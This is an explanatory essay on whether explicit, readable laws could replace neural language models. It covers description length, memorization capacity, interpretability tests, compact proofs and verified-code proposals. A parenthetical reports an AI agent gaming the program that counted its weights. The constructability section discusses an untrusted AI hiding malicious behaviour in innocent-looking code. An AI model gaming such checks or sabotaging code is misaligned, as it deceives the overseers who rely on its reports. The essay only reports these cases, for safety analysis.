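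Just before the output, Steerling-8B splits its internal vector into three parts. The first, $\hat k$, is a mixture of more than 33,000 concepts with names, which the team extracted from millions of documents. The second, $\hat u$, is a mixture of about three times as many concepts that the model learned for itself and that have no names. The third, $\varepsilon$, is whatever is left over. The score for a token $y$ is then an exact sum:

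$$\ell_y=\hat k\cdot W_y+\hat u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y,$$

where $W_y$ is the vector for that token. A reader can break the first term down further and see how much each named concept raised or lowered the token's score.

This costs far less than sparsity does. The team trained many smaller models with and without the concepts, across a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small penalty that did not grow with size. Steerling-8B's average score on standard tests was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Larger models also predicted the named concepts more accurately. (All of these models are well below the strongest current ones, so the result shows only that the penalty is small at this scale.)

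Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from their peak during the main training run. The team blames this mostly on hiding too many tokens at once, which has nothing to do with the concepts. Late in training, the named and unnamed concepts also began to carry overlapping information. This is more worrying, because a named concept explains less if an unnamed one carries some of the same information.

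If the concepts control the output, turning one up should make the model write about it. Madsen and colleagues tested this with 72 concepts after the main run. Turning up a concept made it appear more strongly in the text than asking for it in the prompt did, with scores of 1.07 and 0.91 out of 2. However, the writing was much worse, scoring 0.97 against 1.59 for prompting. About a third of the concepts never switched on, however far they were turned up. The team thinks both problems arose because training had included no such interventions, and they added some in a later phase.

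The team kept the leftover part because forcing every prediction through the concepts hurt the model's abilities too much. In the final model, about 88% of the prediction goes through concepts, including unnamed ones, so even 33,000 named concepts weren't enough on their own.

The concept module makes up only 4% of the model's weights. The rest belong to a fairly ordinary transformer, which determines which concepts apply. For the prompt "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too", a reader might see that a fatigue concept raised the score of "tired", but how the transformer selected that concept would be as hard to follow as in any other language model.

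## How long would explicit laws be, and would they run faster?

A complete set of explicit laws might need far more entries than Steerling-8B's 33,000 named concepts, or far fewer if someone found better concepts. Its length would not determine how fast a computer could apply it, because a short rule can take years to run and a lookup in a huge table can take a fraction of a second.

### Description length

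The description length of a rule system is the number of bits it takes to write the system down. One bit records the answer to a yes-or-no question, so picking one of eight possibilities takes three bits. The shortest possible description of some data is the shortest program that outputs it, and the length of that program is called the data's Kolmogorov complexity. A very short program can output a million repetitions of "ab", but almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits can output the results of a million coin flips.

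No program can compute this minimum for every string, as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* Suppose a program a few thousand bits long could. A slightly longer program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose shortest description exceeds a million bits. That longer program would itself be a description of the string, far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

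The length of any working program is therefore an upper limit on how long the program needs to be, and nobody can be sure that a shorter one doesn't exist. The size of a trained network's file is one such limit for laws that would do the same job. Wolfram thinks ChatGPT's weights are very likely far from the shortest representation of what they do.

Laws of language also have to predict well, so a fair count includes the cost of their mistakes. AlexNot's score handled this by adding the length of the corrections to the length of the program. For text, the equivalent is

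$$L(\text{rules})+\sum_i -\log_2 p(w_i\mid \text{earlier words}),$$

where the sum is the number of bits needed to spell out the text for someone who already has the rules. On the Wall Street Journal, word frequencies alone (perplexity 962) cost 9.9 bits per word, and a table that uses the previous two words (perplexity 109) costs 6.8. Over 38 million words, the table saves about 119 million bits, so it is worth having if it adds fewer bits than that to the rules. Over ten times as much text, it could be ten times as long and still pay for itself. So there is no single right length for the laws of English. It depends on how much English they have to cover, and how accurately.

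### Rules and facts

A single rule for addition covers infinitely many sums, but the year a small museum opened can't be worked out from a rule, so it has to be stored. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that storing such a year takes about 9 bits, because it could be any of roughly 500 years.

A counting argument in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) shows that a network can't get round this. If a network has $W$ weights of $b$ bits each, it has at most $2^{bW}$ possible settings. If there are $K$ questions with $V$ possible answers each, there are $V^K$ possible sets of facts. A network that can store any of these sets needs at least as many settings as there are sets, so

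$$bW\ge K\log_2 V.$$

For a million museums, that comes to about 9 million bits. The same argument applies to a rule book, since a book of $n$ bits has only $2^n$ possible versions. Explicit laws therefore can't save any space on arbitrary facts, so any space they save must come from the other things a network does.

Li's evidence suggests that the rest shrinks quite easily. He wrote 1,400 factual questions, from well known to very obscure, and left out any that a model could answer by calculation. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. But on ordinary tests, small models keep catching up with older large ones, and Li cites an estimate that capability per weight doubles every 3.5 months. If recall of obscure facts had improved at that rate, accuracy at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage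 points a month. Li measured 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

One weakness in the design is that Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This makes accuracy follow size more closely than it otherwise would, but it is harder to see how it could have hidden an improvement over time.

### How much a speaker knows

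Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, made a rough estimate of how much an adult knows about English. For each part of the language, they estimated how uncertain a learner is at first and how uncertain an adult is, and calculated the difference in bits.

| Part of the language | Calculation | Best guess (bits) |
|---|---|---|
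| Speech sounds | 50 sounds × 15 bits | 750 |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words × 10 bits | 400,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit | 12,000,000 |
| Frequencies of words | 40,000 words × 2 bits | 80,000 |
| Syntax | structures of 111 sentences | 697 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, with a range from 0.8 million to 41 million. A child would have to learn nearly 2,000 bits a day for 18 years.

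Word meanings make up 96% of the total and are the least certain part. Mollica and Piantadosi treat a meaning as a small region in a space of 300 dimensions. Learning the word narrows the possibilities from a region of size $R$, covering distant words, to one of size $r$, covering only close neighbours. From distances in WordNet, a database of word meanings, they estimated the number of bits per dimension, $\tfrac12\log_2(R/r)$, at between 0.5 and 2. The standard formula for a bell curve has no ½, which would double the result, but a factor of two hardly matters in an estimate this rough. For their lower limit, Mollica and Piantadosi instead assumed that children are born with 40,000 concepts and only have to match them to 40,000 words, which takes about 554,000 bits.

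The syntax estimate uses 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main constructions of English. A three-word sentence can group its words in two ways, as in "Bill [met John]" and "[Jill's sister] cried", so specifying the right one takes 1 bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so specifying the right one takes about 14 bits. The total for all 111 sentences is 697 bits, about the storage needed for 87 characters of plain text.

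That is surely too low for a grammar that a computer could use. The English Resource Grammar has 45,000 dictionary entries, each belonging to one of 1,400 types. Just recording these types takes up to 470,000 bits, because log₂ 1,400 is about 10.5 bits per entry. But even with this added to the syntax, nearly all of the total length would still be in the words.

Mollica and Piantadosi also left out several things they couldn't estimate, including tone of voice, the conventions of conversation and people's knowledge of which word sequences are probable, which is the knowledge a language model has to supply.

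### How much a network can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information networks store by training them on made-up biographies. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from lists, so they knew how much information the text contained. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, these details come to about 47 bits per person.

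After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per weight, in a form they could use to answer questions. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit. Rounding each weight to 8 bits did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight. When useless text made up seven-eighths of the training data, models with 100 exposures to each useful fact stored only a twentieth as much as they did without it. Marking the useful passages with a special token raised this to about half.

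Morris and colleagues instead measured how much a model can memorize. They trained small transformers on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string held 704 bits of information and had no patterns to learn. As the number of strings grew, the amount the models stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. On real text, models memorized particular passages until they reached capacity, and then began to rely on general patterns.

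More recent figures vary considerably with the set-up. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per weight, as a lower limit, for a small set of weights added to the already trained model Qwen2.5-1.5B. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per weight for small transformers that memorized random labels.

Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion weights. At 2 bits per weight, it could hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, which is nearly 1,300 times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for a speaker. The ratio is about 500 at 0.78 bits per weight and about 2,300 at 3.6. These ratios compare different things, a model's capacity and an estimate of what a person has actually learned, excluding facts about the world. But even if the estimate for the speaker is ten times too low, the vocabulary and grammar of English would fill less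 than a tenth of the model at any of these rates.

The difference matters to anyone who hopes to read the laws. GPT-2 can compress web text to about 1.07 bits per character, according to *Infinity Machine* (2026), a paper about an AI research agent. At that rate, 12.5 million bits correspond to about 2 million words of prose, which a person could read in 130 hours. Reading 16 billion bits would take 19 years without stopping.

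### One weight per word

Wolfram noticed in 2023 that ChatGPT's network had about as many weights as its training text had words, a couple of hundred billion of each. He took this as a clue to how much information language contains. He wrote that it seems to take slightly less than one weight, on average, to carry the information in one word, so the network compresses the text only a little.

Later models don't support this. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight. Morris and colleagues put the ratio for contemporary models at 100 or more. The ratio evidently depends on how much text and computing power a developer chooses to use, so it can't be measuring English.

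The newer ratio supports Wolfram's broader argument better than his own did. Spread over 15 trillion tokens, 16 billion bits is about a thousandth of a bit per token, so the model can't be storing more than a tiny part of its training text and has to rely on regularities. But 16 billion bits can encode an enormous number of separate regularities, so the ratio doesn't show whether a short list would be enough.

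### A small core and a large store

If facts take up most of the space, it makes sense to store them elsewhere. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued for this in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He wants a "cognitive core" that keeps the methods of thinking and looks up most facts, and he guesses that about a billion weights would be enough. He said current models are so large because the internet is mostly garbage and compressing it is "memory work instead of cognitive work". Patel thought the core might be far smaller. Karpathy replied that it would still need some basic knowledge, because nobody can think while looking everything up.

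Cheng, Tian and colleagues at the AI company DeepSeek built a version of this separation, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). An ordinary transformer takes several layers to recognize a familiar name. In "Diana, Princess of Wales", the vector at "Wales" first represents a country, then a royal title, and then the person by about the sixth layer. Their system, Engram, instead looks up such phrases in a table. A fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into an address, the model fetches the vector stored there, and a gate reduces the vector's influence if it doesn't fit the context.

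The model with a table beat one without, although both had the same total number of weights and used the same computation per token. Surprisingly, the table improved scores more on a test of general reasoning (5.0 points) than on a test of knowledge (3.4), perhaps because the early layers no longer had to piece names together. When the team switched the table off, scores on factual questions fell to 29–44% of their normal level, while reading comprehension scores fell only to 81–93%. Switching off something the model trained with can itself cause damage, but the difference between the two kinds of test is large. The model did best when the table got 20–25% of the spare weights, and did worse when the table got nearly all of them.

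Ordinary networks show a similar division. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in the weights that have little effect on average but matter for particular memorized passages. Removing these patterns from a model with 7 billion weights greatly reduced its word-for-word recitation. It also made the model worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but its performance held up on logical reasoning and on questions that supplied the relevant facts. The rules of arithmetic are very short, yet the network apparently stores arithmetic much as it stores facts. This fits the earlier finding that language models add numbers using a collection of rough heuristics.

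Other systems take this separation further. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) combines a core of 160 million weights with a store of 4.6 billion weights for rare knowledge, and fetches only a small part of the store for each document. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports strong results in mathematics from a compact model trained on only 40 billion different tokens, though that model has no separate store yet. *Co-LMLM* (2026) comes closest to what Wolfram wants, at least for facts, which it keeps in an external database that people can read, check and edit. Its models predicted text better than standard ones.

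The blogger Sean Goedecke doubts that the core can be small, because a model may learn a technique from many stored examples and lose it if someone removes them. He also cites Anthropic research in which larger models had more abstract concepts. A small model's "dog" pattern responded to questions about dogs, while a large model also had patterns for "animal" and "pet". Good reasoning may depend on such abstractions, and a small core may not have room for them.

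None of these experiments produced a core that people can read. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, even Karpathy's billion weights could hold 2 billion bits, which is 160 times the estimate for a speaker's whole knowledge of English.

### Adding two numbers

Addition is the best case for Wolfram's claim that explicit laws would be more efficient. Adding 36 and 59 by hand takes two single-digit additions and a carry. The 2023 network performed at least 175 billion calculations for every token, however simple, including the answer to that sum.

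Even a neural network can add with little computation if someone chooses its weights for the purpose. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) shows how to compute each binary digit of a sum with six simple units. Adding 36 and 59 needs only 42 units, because both numbers and their sum, 95, fit into seven binary digits. Each unit takes in at most 14 digits, so the addition takes roughly 600 multiplications, nearly 300 million times fewer than ChatGPT's network needed for one token. *ALTA* (2024) translates the school method into a transformer. The result is clumsier, with six attention heads, 884 rules and two more layers than the longer number has digits.

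The agent in *Infinity Machine* went much further and designed a transformer with only five weights that adds ten-digit numbers. It took eight minutes, cost $1.05 and got all 10,010 test sums right. Five weights are not its full description length, however. To rebuild the network, someone would also have to know how its parts work together, including a code for positions that repeats every 11 places and a special unit for carrying. (In its next session, the agent gamed the program that counts the weights, so such counts need checking.)

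Chatbots can already get most of this saving by sending a sum to a calculator, although the network still has to write the request. It is harder to tell whether explicit laws would be faster at tasks for which nobody has a short method.

### Why a short rule can be slow and a long table fast

Some short rules only describe the answer, so the computer has to search for it. For example, "Find the shortest program that produces these grids" is a complete instruction, but there are about a billion billion programs of 60 bits. Testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 36 years, so AlexNot needs hints and an evolutionary search.

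The number of possible chains of inference grows in a similar way. If ten rules apply at each step, there are 100 million possible chains of eight steps, and most of them don't lead to a useful conclusion. Adding rules to a system like Cyc can therefore slow it down as well as add knowledge. Irreducible processes such as Rule 30 are slow even without any search, because each step requires the result of the one before.

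Ambiguity is the main problem for grammars. By Mollica and Piantadosi's formula, a 21-word sentence has about 6.6 billion possible groupings. A parser avoids building each one separately by reusing the phrases they share, but parsing a typical newspaper sentence with the English Resource Grammar still took about four seconds in 2019. In Cheng and colleagues' speed tests, a plain network with 8 billion weights processed many texts at once on one graphics chip, handling about 6,300 tokens a second in total. That averages about five thousandths of a second for a 30-token sentence.

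The grammar probably needs fewer operations than the network. An ordinary processor core might carry out 10 or 20 billion steps in four seconds, while the network needs about 240 billion multiplications for 30 tokens. But a graphics chip does thousands of multiplications at the same time, and many of a parser's steps depend on earlier ones. Explicit laws could therefore still run slower than a network, unless someone found a way to run them in parallel.

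By contrast, looking up an entry takes about as long in a table of a billion entries as in a table of a thousand, provided the computer can calculate the entry's address. Cheng and colleagues added a table of 100 billion weights to their 8-billion-weight network and kept it in the computer's ordinary memory. The model became 13 times as large but only 2.8% slower, because it uses only a few entries for each token and the computer can fetch them in advance. Many current networks also use only some of their weights for each token. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, a model that used 8.8% of its weights at a time stored nearly as many facts as one that used them all.

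But a table works only if someone can fill it in. A table of all the sums of two ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ entries, while the school method needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Most sentences are also new combinations of words, so a table can supply a familiar phrase like "Princess of Wales", but something else has to compute what comes next.

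## What tests would explicit laws have to pass before they could replace a network?

Length and speed matter only if the laws also do the network's job. Suppose an online pharmacy has a language model read its customers' messages. The model flags those that describe an emergency, so that a pharmacist can phone the customer, and writes replies to the rest. Before replacing it with explicit rules, the pharmacy could reasonably ask for five things:

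1. On ordinary messages, the rules behave as the network does.
2. On unusual messages, they do as well as the network or better.
3. They cover the whole of the network's task.
4. A person can read them and work out what they will do.
5. They don't cost too much to run.

A set of rules can fail any one of these tests and pass the other four. "Flag every message" fits on one line, takes almost no computation, never misses an emergency and leaves no replies to write, but it is wrong about nearly every ordinary message. Rules that flagged exactly the right messages would still leave the replies unwritten. A rule book with a million clauses might pass the other tests and still be unreadable. The laws of physics are short and in principle cover everything in a customer's body, but a computer using them to simulate an overdose atom by atom would finish far too late to help.

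### Right 99% of the time

Failure on unusual inputs is the easiest kind to overlook. Say the pharmacy gets 10,000 messages, of which 100 describe an emergency, and the network sorts them all correctly. Someone proposes a simple rule instead, which flags any message containing "overdose" or "too many pills". The rule catches 20 of the emergencies. It also flags 20 harmless messages, such as a student's question about overdose statistics. It therefore disagrees with the network on 80 + 20 messages and agrees on 99%, yet it misses four emergencies out of five. "I gave her the adult syrup by mistake and she won't wake up" contains neither phrase. (A rule that never flags anything would also score 99%.)

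The pharmacy can catch this by scoring the emergencies separately, but only if it knows which rare messages matter. Random testing is a poor way to find out. If a rule set goes wrong on one message in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random messages has a 90% chance of finding no failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 messages without a failure. Averages can also hide rare failures. When programs replaced a quarter of a model's attention heads, perplexity rose by 16%, which could mean slight damage everywhere or severe damage in a few places.

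Explicit laws also shouldn't have to match the network where the network is wrong. For example, Wolfram's trained transformer makes mistakes on long strings of parentheses that the textbook rule handles correctly.

Rewording is a good way to produce unusual inputs, because the correct behaviour should hardly change. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used it to test readable stand-ins for parts of networks, including sparse autoencoders. In their example, a sentence about growing a pathogen activates features for the biological sense of "culture". After a small paraphrase, the strongest features are about workplace culture, and a safety auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

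They compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording a sentence. In the most fragile of the nine stand-ins they tested, a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, swapping one word for a synonym left only eight or nine of the 20 in place in the worst layer. Rephrasing the whole sentence left about two. This instability comes partly from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction after 21% of the one-word swaps.

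Ladner and Althoff also calculated a guaranteed limit on how far a stand-in can differ from the original under any choice of synonyms. A new training method lowered this limit by about 90%. But they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive, and their method handles one layer at a time.

### Explicit rules that nobody understands

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Every line is explicit, but reading one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months, and the reader would probably still not know why the hypothesis is true.

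Cyc's 30 million assertions raise the same difficulty, both because the list is long and because the rules interact. A million rules form about 500 billion pairs, and in any pair one rule may override the other. To predict how the rules will handle a new message, a reader has to know which ones apply and which of those takes precedence. A million rules can therefore be as hard to understand as a million weights in a network, where each weight is simple and the difficulty is in how they combine.

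A short list of numbers can be opaque too. The Alignment Research Center published a set of tiny networks, described in *AlgZoo*. One has 432 weights, few enough to print on a page, and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The center's researchers put substantial effort into explaining it and failed. The largest of the networks that they more or less fully understand has 32 weights.

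Their standard requires an explanation to let someone calculate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by running it on random examples. They met this standard for a network with ten weights that compares two numbers. With a handful of calculations, they found that it errs about once in 13,000 cases. Measuring that error rate by running the network would have taken tens of thousands of examples. Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026) still described matching the accuracy of sampling as surprisingly difficult for networks of this size.

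### Can someone rebuild it from a description?

A more practical test of readability is to describe a model in words and see whether it can be rebuilt from the description. Mehta and colleagues did this with transformers that an AI agent had written by hand. The agent described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session then wrote a new network from only the description and the task.

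For the 13 tasks with an exact method, every rebuilt network answered all the hidden test examples correctly. On the four language tasks, accuracy fell by about 1.4 percentage points on average. But a session that already knows Euclid's method could write a correct network for common divisors without any description, so accuracy alone proves little. Mehta and colleagues therefore ran a control in which sessions got the task but no description. On the exact tasks, networks rebuilt from descriptions typically had 1.74 times as many weights as the originals, while the control networks had about 2,000 times as many. On the language tasks, the correlation with the originals' answers was 0.74 for the rebuilt networks and 0.51 for the control networks.

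The test can also show that a description leaves something out. The agent wrote an 865-line program that predicts brain responses to pictures. The program's predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.488, while versions rebuilt from a 185-word summary reached 0.451.

As a test of laws of language, this has two weaknesses. First, the reader is an AI model that already knows a great deal, so it can get more from "use Euclid's method" than most people would. A stricter test would give the description to a person and ask what the model it describes will do with new inputs. Second, a short description can't hold much information. At the rate at which GPT-2 compresses web text, 200 words hold about 1,300 bits, while the film-review network's 1,515 word patterns would take more than ten times that, even at 10 bits each. The fresh session must therefore have made up most of its own list.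 By the earlier estimate of what a speaker knows about English, a full description would take nearly 10,000 texts of this length, so testers would have to check the laws piece by piece.

Success on test examples also doesn't guarantee success on other inputs, as Mehta and colleagues point out. They tested the common-divisor network only on numbers of up to three digits.

### Short proofs about a network

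A proof can cover every input in a stated range. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used the length of such a proof to measure how well someone understands a network. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million of them, which takes no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof has to use that understanding. The network's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to. If the input is 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention, and it gets more if the others are smaller. A proof that uses this fact can check a few representative inputs and assume the worst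 case for the rest.

| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into parts | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use what each part does | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is not quite true. The networks also contain small irregularities that nobody can explain. In practice these mostly cancel out, but the proof has to assume that they all reduce accuracy as much as possible. Some of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003% for networks that were right 99.9% of the time.

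*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test for any explanation of how a network works, because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. The main obstacle has been that people had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which describes the activity of many layers with one list of features. The researchers tested it on a story-writing model with 33 million weights. The guarantees were informative for individual layers of neurons, but errors accumulated across the whole model until its guarantees were uninformative. A survey passage in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also reports that proof-based methods still work only on small models.

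Verification also has a limit in principle. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that a sound verification system can't certify every truth about objects that contain much more information than the system does, however fast the computer is. This is one more reason to want short laws, though it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs.

### Turning what a network has learned into verified code

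Some researchers want to replace neural networks mainly for safety. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose a way to do this. In their plan, a neural network first learns to do a task. AI tools then extract what it has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification written by people. Computers would run only code that carries such a proof, and the network itself would never go into use.

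They base this on the claim that "the black box helps for learning, not for execution." Training can improve a network by gradually adjusting its weights, but a program can't be improved gradually in the same way. Once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, ordinary code can run it just as fast. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and one checker for a large library of mathematics takes only 300 lines of Python.

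The plan has worked on a very small scale. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add. An automatic tool turned it into Python code, and his team proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

The proofs looked like a major obstacle in 2023, but they look much less like one now. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved it correct for every possible input. But people wrote zlib, so its algorithm was already explicit. Nobody has extracted the abilities of a large language model into proven code like this. The claim that the code would run just as fast assumes that the network contains a compact algorithm. If the network's skill consists of small regularities that take billions of bits to describe, the code would have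 to include them too, and it would then be the same network in a different notation.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that any safety property of a finite computer either can be proved or can fail. They are right, but the proof may consist of checking every case, which took 140 trillion calculations even for four small numbers.

Writing the specification is harder still. The rule that nobody may log in without valid credentials is easy to state, but Tegmark and Omohundro also want machines that make DNA to refuse any sequence without a proof that it is safe for people. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes verified software but thinks it could not compete well enough with generally capable AI to replace it.

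Even a good specification applies only to a description of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which develops a broader version of the plan, therefore asks for a model of the world as well as a specification and a verifier. The guarantee is only as reliable as that model. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out that a robot running a verified program can still act unsafely if its sensors are wrong or an action has an effect the model didn't predict.

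### Plainly coded AI

Gédéon and Segerie (2024) ask for less certainty and rely more on ordinary engineering. In their proposal, constructability, language models write an AI system as readable code and improve it through small changes. People and other AI systems review and test each change before accepting it. At first, the code could call small specialized networks for tasks such as recognizing shapes.

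Their best precedent is Stockfish, a chess program that already played better than any human before it adopted deep learning in 2020. Over the period they examined, its Elo rating rose by more than 700 points while its code stayed about the same length. Their own prototype recognizes a kind of flower by combining detectors for petals and for the central disc. It scored 76% on a test where guessing would score 50%, while a single small network scored 92%. The detectors were themselves networks, so only the way they were combined was readable.

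They also estimate how large a full system might be. A person who learned one new concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts, which would take 100 million lines of code at ten lines each. They find this reassuring because macOS is about as long. But no single person can read all of macOS either, so this code would pass the readability test only if people could understand each module without knowing the others.

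Readers of the proposal also pointed out that a clever programmer can hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent, which is the aim of the Underhanded C Contest. If the AI that writes the code can't be trusted, reviewers would have to catch every bug, because any bug might be deliberate. One commenter suggested allowing only code that is easy to check, for example by requiring a fixed limit on every loop. Gédéon and Segerie assume for now that the AI isn't deeply deceptive, which is a strong assumption for a safety plan.

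Another commenter asked for a demonstration with text instead of pictures. The proposal was still under discussion in February 2026, when a seminar series posted a talk on it by Segerie and Gedeon. AI agents can certainly write the code now. Mehta and colleagues came closest to the requested demonstration with language networks written by agents, but these sorted questions much less accurately than a trained network did.

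### Learning from a network without using it

People can also study a network and then use what they learn without running it. Gédéon and Segerie mention researchers who extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a network that plays far better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. The grandmasters gained new ideas, but this didn't produce a program that plays like AlphaZero, since somebody would still have to put the concepts into code.

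In a smaller example, ARC's researchers did replace a network, one with 432 weights. They noticed that several neurons keep track of the largest number so far while leaving one position out. They built a network by hand that does this for all ten positions, and it was right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the original. Understanding part of a network can therefore help people build a more accurate one, even while most of the original remains unexplained.

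This is safe only if people check what they learn. The hand-built network was easy to test because the question of which number is second-largest has a definite answer. If people misread what a network had learned about medicine, their mistake could do harm even with the network switched off. For a pharmacy, what people learned would also have to cover millions of ordinary messages, and a business that could use the network itself would have little reason to wait for that.

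### Checking the output instead

Mathematicians have recently shown that they can check a network's proof without understanding the network. Lean's developers announced full confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after Alpöge published it. They didn't need to trust Claude or know how it found the proof. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step, and because programmers have written versions of it in several languages, a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Checking a proof can also be faster than finding it. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for fluid flow, and 17 more to formalize and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* (2026).

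Errors get through where nobody has run such a check. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, and corrected 14 others. Some of the results had no Lean version, and OpenAI had warned that the unverified ones might contain mistakes.

People still have to understand what the computer has checked. For Navier–Stokes, a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In November five physicists approved a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. Mint's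 *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they confirmed the Lean statement matched the problem but did not claim to understand the 1,147-page written proof in full. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that the statement is too weak and that the official description of the prize problem expressly rules out this kind of existence proof. Lean can't settle whether the theorem is the one people wanted.

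The approach works well when a correct result has a precise definition that a computer can apply, as with proofs, sums and fully specified programs. A robot's task is harder to check. *When the World Is the Test Suite* finds that checking a robot's program, or whether it runs, overstates how often the robot physically does the right thing. Most language has no such checker. No program can certify that a summary is fair or a joke is funny, and a second language model used to judge them would also be opaque.

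The pharmacy could check parts of its network's work. A few lines of code can compare every dose in a reply with a table of safe maximums and block any reply that exceeds them. That rule is explicit, quick to run and easy to read, and it works however the network produced the reply. But no such rule can check whether the network was right to treat a parent's message as routine. That check depends on what the message means, so it would require the laws that the pharmacy was looking for.
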